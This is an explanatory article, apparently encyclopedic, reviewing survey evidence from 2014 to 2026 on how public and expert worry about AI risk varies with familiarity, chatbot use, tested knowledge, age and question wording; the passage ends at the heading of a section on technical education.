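# Public opinion on AI risk and how it varies with familiarity, expertise and time spent on the topic

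## What the surveys measure and who counts as an expert

Public opinion on AI risk is what people think about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, from lost jobs and false news stories to a permanent loss of human control. Pollsters, universities and governments have surveyed it since the mid-2010s. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, more than half of them from the last two years of that period. Other researchers have asked similar questions of people who build or study AI.

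Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

It is harder to say how that worry changes as people learn more about AI. Specialists disagree widely about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of such a catastrophe, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Both men know a great deal about AI, so knowing about AI does not by itself determine a person's view. Part of the difficulty is that "knowing about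 AI" can mean several different things.

### Kinds of familiarity

Surveys can most easily measure whether a person has heard of AI. In June 2025, 47% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read "a lot" about it. That group could include both people who have read many books on AI and people who have only seen a year of headlines.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. But many people use AI without knowing it. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from October 2022 in which 68% of adults had used common tools that run on AI, such as email filters, and 41% did not know that those tools involved AI.

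A few surveys also test what people know. In a 2018 test, only 28% of US adults correctly said that Netflix or Amazon recommendations use AI. Most surveys only ask people to rate their own knowledge, and these ratings are not very reliable. The polling company Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its polls, and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person.

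People with technical expertise in AI may still know little about the arguments that it might be dangerous. Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) or had worked in it for at least a year. The share who had at most heard of a concept was 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the latter term at all, which does not fit the detailed results.) The few safety researchers in the sample, whose job is to stop AI systems from doing harm, knew the risk vocabulary well but were weaker on difficult machine learning concepts.

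Another measure is years in the field. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how long they had worked in their area, and the median answer was five years. They also asked how much thought the researchers had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Experience in the field and thought about these effects need not go together. Someone can spend twenty years on image recognition and hardly ever think about extinction. A law student who has never trained a model can read every major argument about it in one summer.

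"Familiarity" is a loose word for how much a person has heard about, used or learned about AI. Technical training is narrower and means formal education or work in machine learning or computer science. Engagement with risk arguments is how much a person has read, heard or thought about the ways AI could cause serious harm.

### Direction and strength of opinion

The direction of an opinion about AI is the side a person leans towards, worry or optimism. Its strength is how certain or extreme the view is, whichever way it leans. For example, two neighbours, Ana and Ben, might each start out as concerned as they are excited about AI. If, after a year of reading about it, Ana is sure it will be a disaster and Ben is sure it will cure most diseases, their average level of worry has not changed, but both now hold much stronger opinions.

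In May 2023 the polling company YouGov asked UK adults how well they understood the issues around AI and how they felt about its impact. Dreksler and colleagues report that among people who claimed to understand "a great deal", 40% were optimistic and 43% pessimistic. Among those who claimed no understanding, 5% were optimistic and 28% pessimistic. The share who were neither was 17% in the first group and 67% in the second. The first group was therefore more likely to take a side, but taking a side does not mean being certain of it, and respondents rated their own knowledge.

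People can be both optimistic and worried about AI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### How the question shapes the answer

Asking people whether they are "more concerned than excited" about AI requires them to weigh two feelings, while they can answer "how high is the risk?" without considering the benefits. Pew asked the same 5,023 US adults both kinds of question in June 2025. In its overview of the results, 50% were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2025). *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. About 15% rated both as high, and the question about concern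 and excitement cannot identify them.

Question wording can change whether the public appears positive or negative about AI. In May 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10; 41% gave a positive score and 27% a negative one. The same month, YouGov asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's impact; 19% were optimistic and 35% pessimistic. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

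"Concern" is ambiguous. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may call a scenario extremely concerning because it would be terrible, because it is likely, or both, and the answers do not show which. Dreksler and colleagues add that people may be thinking of themselves or of society as a whole.

How worried people appear to be about an AI risk depends partly on whether a survey asks them to rate each risk separately or choose from a list. Respondents who rate risks separately can express concern about all of them. In a 2023 poll of about 1,000 registered US voters, 81% were very or extremely concerned about AI being used to hack their personal data, and 50% were that concerned about AI causing human extinction. Choosing from a list makes respondents prioritize, so a risk that worries half of them can still rank low. When a polling firm offered US adults seven possible risks from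 advanced AI in 2023, they chose increasing unemployment most often, at 44%.

Answers to questions about probability depend partly on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another random group of the same researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers, probably by bringing a concrete story to mind. Wording also affects estimates of dates. Researchers asked for the probability of human-level AI by given years put the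 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year that matched given probabilities put it 17 years away. The answer scale also affects the answers, especially for tiny probabilities.

Finally, some people have no opinion. Only 11% of the survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used offer "I don't know" as an answer, and without that option, these people have to invent a view or skip the question.

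### Samples, margins and response rates

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a known population so that they can generalise the results to it. Pew recruits its standing panel this way, writing to randomly chosen household addresses from a US Postal Service file and inviting the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, through a commercial panel, a link or an event. Of the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or any other adjustment.

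Random selection lets pollsters estimate how far a survey result is likely to be from the true figure. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 adults at random and 52% of them are worried about AI. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 points, so the true figure probably lies between 49% and 55%. Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 are over 50, although over-50s make up only half the population, and that 60% of them are worried, compared with 40% of younger people. Weighting counts each group at its true share of the population, which here lowers the estimate from 52% to 50%. For a subgroup of only 100 people, such as daily chatbot users, the margin of error grows to nearly 10 points, so comparisons between more and less familiar people are much less precise than the overall estimate.

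The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, and nonresponse can add error beyond it. In the August 2024 survey for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 91% of the panel members whom Pew approached completed the survey, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. Weighting corrects for differences on which Pew has population figures. If people who answer surveys are more curious about technology than others of the same age and education, weighting on those traits will not remove that difference.

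Opt-in samples can be much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' question about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The survey's organisers attribute the gap partly to self-selection, and also to a small change in wording, the use of answer bands and the two years between the surveys.

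### Who counts as an AI expert

No official list of AI experts exists, so each research team writes its own definition. The most common definition is someone who has published AI research. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. This definition excludes engineers who build AI systems but do not publish, and scholars of law, ethics or risk who publish elsewhere. It also doesn't test skill at prediction. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI research and have, as far as the team knows, no unusual talent for forecasting.

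Pew defined experts more broadly for its survey. It approached people living in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences, including the research meeting NeurIPS, a conference on fairness and accountability, and trade events such as an AI in finance summit. A summit speaker counts as much as someone who published at NeurIPS, and the survey excludes experts living outside the country.

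Field sorted respondents by current job. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, about ten people at most, were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated. Grouping people by job also introduces a selection effect, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up safety work.

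Reported expert opinion depends in large part on who counts as an expert. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports polls from around 2013 of several groups that could each reasonably be called experts. They included participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Most of the conference participants did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress.

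Surveys of the public often identify experts by what respondents report about themselves, such as a rating of their own expertise, a computer science degree or a technical job. People are less likely to be mistaken about having a degree than about how well they understand AI, but the degree may be decades old and unrelated to AI.

Most of the experts whom researchers contact do not reply, however "expert" is defined. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) received responses from 20% of the machine learning researchers they contacted in 2019. Those who replied had lower citation scores than those who did not, and were more likely to work in universities. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the topic so that strong feelings about risk would not affect who replied. After a slow start, Pew Research Center rewrote its invitations to stress the subject,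 which may have attracted the people who care about it most. It received 1,013 responses from 7,933 addresses. Pew could not weight these responses as it can in a survey of the general public, because nobody knows the make-up of the population of AI experts.

### Four hypotheses

Researchers have long asked whether knowledge changes attitudes to technologies such as nuclear power. For AI, there are four simple possibilities. Familiarity may calm people, because a tool they understand or use every day seems less strange, and the worried share should then fall as familiarity rises. It may alarm people, because they learn what can go wrong, and the worried share should then rise. It may harden the view a person already holds, in which case the worried and optimistic camps would both grow, the middle would shrink, and the average might not move. Or it may make no difference, and any pattern would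 come from something else, such as age or education.

Different hypotheses may hold for different kinds of familiarity. Using a chatbot every day could make a person less worried about AI, while an hour spent on the arguments about extinction could make the same person more worried. A single survey can also match a hypothesis for the wrong reason, because people who are already worried may be more likely to seek out those arguments.

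## How public worry about AI has changed since 2018

Polls that repeat a question every year can show whether worry grew as AI became familiar to most people. One of the fullest early surveys of American opinion on AI dates from 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. YouGov collected the 2,000 responses, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which housed their research centre.

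Opinion was more divided on "high-level machine intelligence", which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, 31% favoured developing it and 27% opposed it. About 26% expected the results to be good and 34% expected them to be bad, including the 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that explicitly covered human extinction.

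People nonetheless thought harm from AI was less likely than most other global risks. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to judge the likelihood of risks from a list of 15. In GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, the appendix to their report, harmful consequences of AI have an average likelihood of 45%, level with synthetic biology as the lowest on the list. Cyber attacks are at 68% and natural disasters at 69%.

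The 2026 polls use different questions, so the 2018 figures give only a rough starting level. The questions about jobs are the most comparable. In 2018, 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, 27% agreed and about a quarter did not know. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. Despite the different wording, a gap that wide probably reflects some real change. When Pew asked the same question in August 2024, 64% expected fewer jobs, which supports this.

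### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

The longest American series on general worry about AI comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked six times about concern and excitement over "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life".

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
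| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after first explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do. Pew then shortened the question, but the first two results are almost identical, so the change of wording probably mattered little.

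Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the December survey. In the following months, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, and AI received a great deal of news coverage. Pew's totals cannot separate the effect of trying a chatbot from the effect of reading warnings about one.

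Since then the total has hardly changed, rising from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2025 figure had the same margin, the margin on the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so the rise could be chance.

The balance of concern between the parties has shifted. Until 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. The national figure had barely changed since 2023, so a general rise in worry cannot by itself explain why the gap closed. Later polls suggest that Democrats are now the more worried party. In an October 2026 ABC News poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for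 society.

### Worry in daily life

Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still seldom think about it. In April 2023, during the jump in Pew's series, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The 2,444 respondents were an opt-in sample from the online panel Prolific, and Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the US population.

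In a Rethink Priorities survey, 48% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. A Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found only 9% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm. Rethink Priorities points out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also gave respondents more options for how much good or harm they expected.

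None of the 2026 polls here repeats the question about daily worry, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 72%. The nearest evidence is about political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. After three years of news about AI, it was evidently still not a leading political concern for most voters, though people can worry about something every day and still rank the cost of living above it.

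### The polls of 2026

Several other series track opinion over shorter periods. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025 that 44% of US adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38% thought it would do more good than harm. The university's interviewers call random phone numbers and speak to people live. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026 and found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the change may have come from undecided people taking a side, although the totals cannot show who changed their answers.

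The harm figure did not keep rising. It was 53% in a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, so the difference from March is within the margin of error.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said it was, the highest share so far and up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise since August may not be real. Only 11% called the effect positive. About half were unsure or did not answer, which helps explain why the negative share is so much lower than in other polls.

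Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Pew's data show a plateau over those two years, but neither series shows an improvement in 2026.

Questions about which harms people fear give a more detailed picture. For ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), Ipsos asked respondents to rate several risks of AI's growth. The shares who called the risk high were:

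- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from its probability panel on 9–13 October, according to the full release, which the local news site The Pulse of NH reprinted. Ipsos asked only half of the sample some of the questions, and the margin of error for those is 2.8 points. The gap between extinction and the other risks is still far too large to be due to chance.

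No comparable trend exists for fear of extinction, because the most similar pairs of questions show opposite changes. Concern appears to have risen steeply. In an early 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But the share calling extinction from AI very or somewhat likely appears to have fallen steeply, from 44% in the same YouGov poll to 27% of voters in Jain's 2026 poll. The pollsters also used different samples and response options. Rethink Priorities got much lower figures in 2023 when it added a deadline: 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50.

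The September polls were also taken at an unusual time, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about harmful use by people and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

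Few people want to stop AI altogether. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing its development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

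### Strong feelings and personal stakes

Most of the strong feeling about AI is negative. In the October ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Far more people chose "extremely bad" (17%) than "extremely good" (2%). Quinnipiac found a similar pattern in March when it asked about concern and excitement separately. In that poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited, while 8% were not concerned at all and 33% were not excited at all.

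People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In an October 2025 web survey of 2,519 adults (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The gap is widest for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025.

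Poll answers about AI's effect on society may reflect what people have read or heard, while answers about its effect on their own lives depend more on what has happened to them. If many people start losing their jobs to AI, answers to the personal questions should change most.

### Other countries

The trends described so far are all from the United States, where people are unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's comparison. Dreksler and colleagues, whose review runs to January 2025, judge that both the British and American publics may lean towards concern, although surveys vary. People in China and India are often more optimistic than people in Britain or the United States.

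Some of this difference is older than ChatGPT. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed surveys from around the world and found rising awareness of AI, with higher trust in it among people living in East Asia. But Western publics already held similar views on the need for caution. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether they agreed that AI and robots need careful management, a statement also used in Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In the United States 82% agreed, compared with 88% in the European Union and 91% in the United Kingdom. But 12% of Americans answered "don't know", more than twice the European share. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both the United States and the European Union, and 96% in the United Kingdom.

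These comparisons of levels cannot show whether other countries also had a jump in 2023. Dreksler and colleagues found mixed evidence on how sentiment was changing and list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

### Whether worry rose in step with awareness and use

The share of Pew Research Center respondents who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026, when Pew dropped a short introduction from the question. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the questions differed slightly. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one.

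Awareness of AI has grown more steadily than worry about it. From 2022 to 2025, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points each year. Concern rose by 14 points in the first year, then fell by 1 point in each of the next two. If hearing about AI steadily made people more worried, concern should have risen in those two years as well.

The correlation coefficient shows the same thing. It runs from −1, when one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, when both rise together in a straight line. From 2022 to 2026, the correlation between Pew's awareness and concern figures is 0.72, which looks strong, but without 2022 it is −0.40. The positive relationship therefore depends entirely on the change between 2022 and 2023. With so few points, neither coefficient is reliable, and a chart with two rising lines could easily mislead readers.

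Even if familiarity and worry had risen together every year, that would not show that familiarity caused worry. The same events could drive both. A new chatbot that writes convincing essays, for example, gives people something to try, fills the news and makes teachers and copywriters anxious. Worry could also lead people to read about AI.

National totals also don't show which individuals changed. In a town of 100 people, the number who use chatbots might rise from 30 to 50 in a year while the number who worry about AI rises from 40 to 60. The 20 new users may be the same 20 people who have started to worry, or the newly worried may all be people who have never used a chatbot and dislike what their neighbours are doing with it. To tell these cases apart, a pollster would have to follow the same people over time and compare those whose use changed with those whose use did not. Even then, something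 else, such as a new job, might explain both the change in use and the change in worry.

### The reversal by age

Comparing age groups gives a slightly finer test. The figures below come from two reports. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down Pew's question about concern by age, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers chatbot use in a survey of 5,119 adults.

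| Age | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Use chatbots, 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 41% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 25% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 12% | 23% |

In 2023, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 19 points higher among those over 65 than among those under 30. By 2026 that gap was 4 points. Young adults had become much more worried, while people aged 50 to 64 had become much less worried and are now the least concerned age group.

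Changes in chatbot use do not explain this pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, use rose by 11 points among both under-30s and people over 65, but concern rose by 16 points in the younger group and did not rise in the older one. Among people aged 50 to 64, use rose by 17 points and concern fell by 9.

Some of the change among young adults comes from turnover, since about a quarter of the 18–29 group was replaced between 2023 and 2026 as some people turned 18 and others turned 30. But many young adults must also have changed their minds. If the remaining three-quarters had stayed at 42%, then 94% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

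How far the age pattern has reversed depends on the question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those over 65. But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger. Without the unsure respondents, the figures are about 52% and 44%, which reduces the gap from 13 points to 8. In the October ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over said AI was bad for society. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over.

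Other results show no reversal. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008) and 39% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) were very concerned about AI, a difference too small to be meaningful. CBS News reported in September that views did not closely follow age. The polls also conflict on jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z was the most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, at 81%, but a May poll of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses.

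The reversal is also less complete for extinction, because in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey the belief that extinction from AI was at all likely was already more common among younger people. At the time, Pew was finding that the young were the least concerned about AI in daily life. Young people in 2023 could apparently find AI useful or exciting and still think a distant catastrophe was possible.

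Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of the March results that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions". That is a fair description of how the generations differ on jobs, but it does not show that using AI makes young people pessimistic. Young adults, unlike their grandparents, also have most of their working lives ahead of them, and the heaviest users among them could still be the most optimistic.

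## Awareness, use and knowledge of AI among the public

Several teams have tested whether the heaviest users of AI are also the least worried by measuring use and worry in the same people. Others have measured awareness, knowledge or education. Their results seem to conflict. A review by Dreksler and colleagues concluded that knowledge of AI does not reliably predict attitudes, and that the type of attitude, the type of knowledge and the application of AI in question all probably matter. Most of the conflict is about enthusiasm for AI, and the results on worry are more consistent than they first appear.

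### Awareness

People who are more aware of AI worry more about some of its uses and less about others. At the end of 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed more than 4,000 UK adults about specific uses of AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who felt better informed about facial recognition were less likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. People who were more aware of targeted advertising on social media were also more concerned about it. But people who were more aware of AI in science, education, healthcare and robotics were more likely to see those uses as beneficial.

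One possible reason is that facial recognition and targeted advertising let companies or governments watch people who may not have agreed to it, while patients have a lot to gain from a program that spots cancer early. The survey cannot confirm this, and people who already dislike surveillance may also read more about it.

These opposite patterns make answers to general questions about AI hard to interpret. Someone who has read a lot about both facial recognition and cancer scans may answer "are you worried about AI?" based on whichever comes to mind. A survey could therefore find no link between awareness and general worry even if awareness affected worry about each use.

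### Use

People who use chatbots are slightly less worried about AI than people who do not. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. The sample came from a commercial panel and matched the population on age, sex, education, region and race, but it was not a probability sample. Respondents said how often they used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT, and rated their concern about eight possible developments from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.45. After controls, using an AI tool was associated with a rating 0.26 points lower, about the same as the gap between men and women.

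The 0.26 seems to be the difference between users and non-users, though this is not quite clear. Palm and colleagues recorded use in five steps, from never to daily, but their results label it "Used AI Tool", and the size of the standard error also suggests a comparison of two groups. If 0.26 were instead the difference for each step, daily users would be about one point less concerned than people who never use such tools.

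Use was much more strongly linked to enthusiasm for AI. On similar seven-point scales, users were 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI and 0.65 points more inclined to think its benefits outweigh its risks. The difference may partly arise because several of the eight developments had little to do with chatbots, such as kindergarten children learning to read from robots that look like kittens, or robots becoming conscious. Someone who likes using ChatGPT for emails could easily dislike both.

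Palm and colleagues controlled for sex, race, education, income, party and religiosity, and also for trust in science and attitudes to innovation. Controlling for the last two could hide part of the effect of ChatGPT use on worry. For example, if using ChatGPT makes people more willing to let Silicon Valley innovate freely, and this makes them less worried, the controls remove that part of the effect. But low worry could also lead to use, because people who are not worried about AI are probably more willing to try it.

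Using AI does not seem to make people want fewer safeguards. In a 2023 Ipsos survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, AI users supported a range of precautions, including security testing before release, more than non-users did.

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 or so in 2020. They report that people with more familiarity and expertise were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and autonomous cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. In 2020 the researchers scored familiarity from 0 to 5, based on people's use of AI at home or at work, their use of services that recommend films or music, and their answers to two knowledge questions. Going from low to high familiarity was associated with a 9% increase in support for self-driving vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. When the researchers tested each part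 of the score separately, they found that support was linked mostly to use. Answers to the knowledge questions had no significant link with support, perhaps because the questions were too hard.

The same surveys suggest that experience of handing over a task matters too. Among people who had never used ride-sharing apps, 42% supported self-driving vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had used the apps before the pandemic and so had already let a stranger drive them. But people were less keen on AI when it would take over something they were used to doing themselves. Experience of AI and experience of the task can therefore have opposite effects on support.

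None of these surveys followed the same people as they started to use AI, which would give much better evidence about cause. The largest international study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), comes closest. It compares 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024, and finds that both use and worry rose. But these are national totals, with the same weakness as the American ones.

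### Self-rated and tested knowledge

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge are a poor guide to how worried they are. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate their knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 possible harms, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. They were an opt-in sample from Clearer Thinking's own recruitment platform. In *Study Report*, Travis M. averaged each person's 16 answers into one score. This was reasonable because people who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others (average correlation 0.48).

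Self-rated knowledge did not predict the concern score in a regression that also included age, gender, education, income, politics and religiosity. Travis M. then looked for a curved relationship, in case concern rose or fell sharply among people who rated their knowledge highest, and found none. The rank correlation between knowledge and concern was −0.06, not statistically significant.

This does not rule out a small link. With 403 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 1.96/√403, or 0.1, so the true figure could be between about −0.16 and 0.04. Only 10 participants called themselves experts, and only one claimed no knowledge. Everyone read at least a one-sentence definition of each harm before rating it, which may have narrowed the gap between people who already knew about these harms and people who did not.

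By contrast, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in the seven studies of *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on topics such as where companies use AI and how it works, and used a shorter 17-question test in some studies. In one study, 1,006 participants, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do each of five tasks, such as writing a funny story or designing a business plan. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, so the preference of someone with 18 correct answers would on average be one point lower than that of someone with 8.

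People who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it, though most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues surveyed 36 executives at a large European insurer, and all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues also measured fear of AI in a study of 1,000 people from the online panel Prolific, who rated statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans". People who scored lower on the knowledge test were more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, yet were slightly more willing to use it. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so a person one standard deviation above the average score would be about 0.4 points less afraid than a person one standard deviation below it.

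According to Tully and colleagues, people who know little about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. A program that writes a love poem is more amazing to someone who thinks this requires feelings than to someone who knows the program learned patterns from a large amount of text. In the sample of 1,006, people who scored lower on AI knowledge rated AI as more magical, and this statistically explained part of the difference in preferences.

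To test the explanation further, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned another 1,006 people to rate either tasks that seem to need human qualities or tasks that do not. Each correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points for the first type of task and raised it by 0.08 for the second. This fits the explanation, because tasks like calculation should not seem magical to anyone.

Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and give middling ratings to every task. Careful respondents mostly want a human for human-seeming tasks and may be happy to have a computer do calculations, so the random clicker will seem more open than they are to AI for human-seeming tasks and less open to it for calculations. Tully and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks in several of the studies, which reduces this problem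 but may not remove it. In their study of 234 undergraduates, 42% failed the check, but the link between low scores and willingness to use AI for assignments was significant with or without those students.

### Technical education

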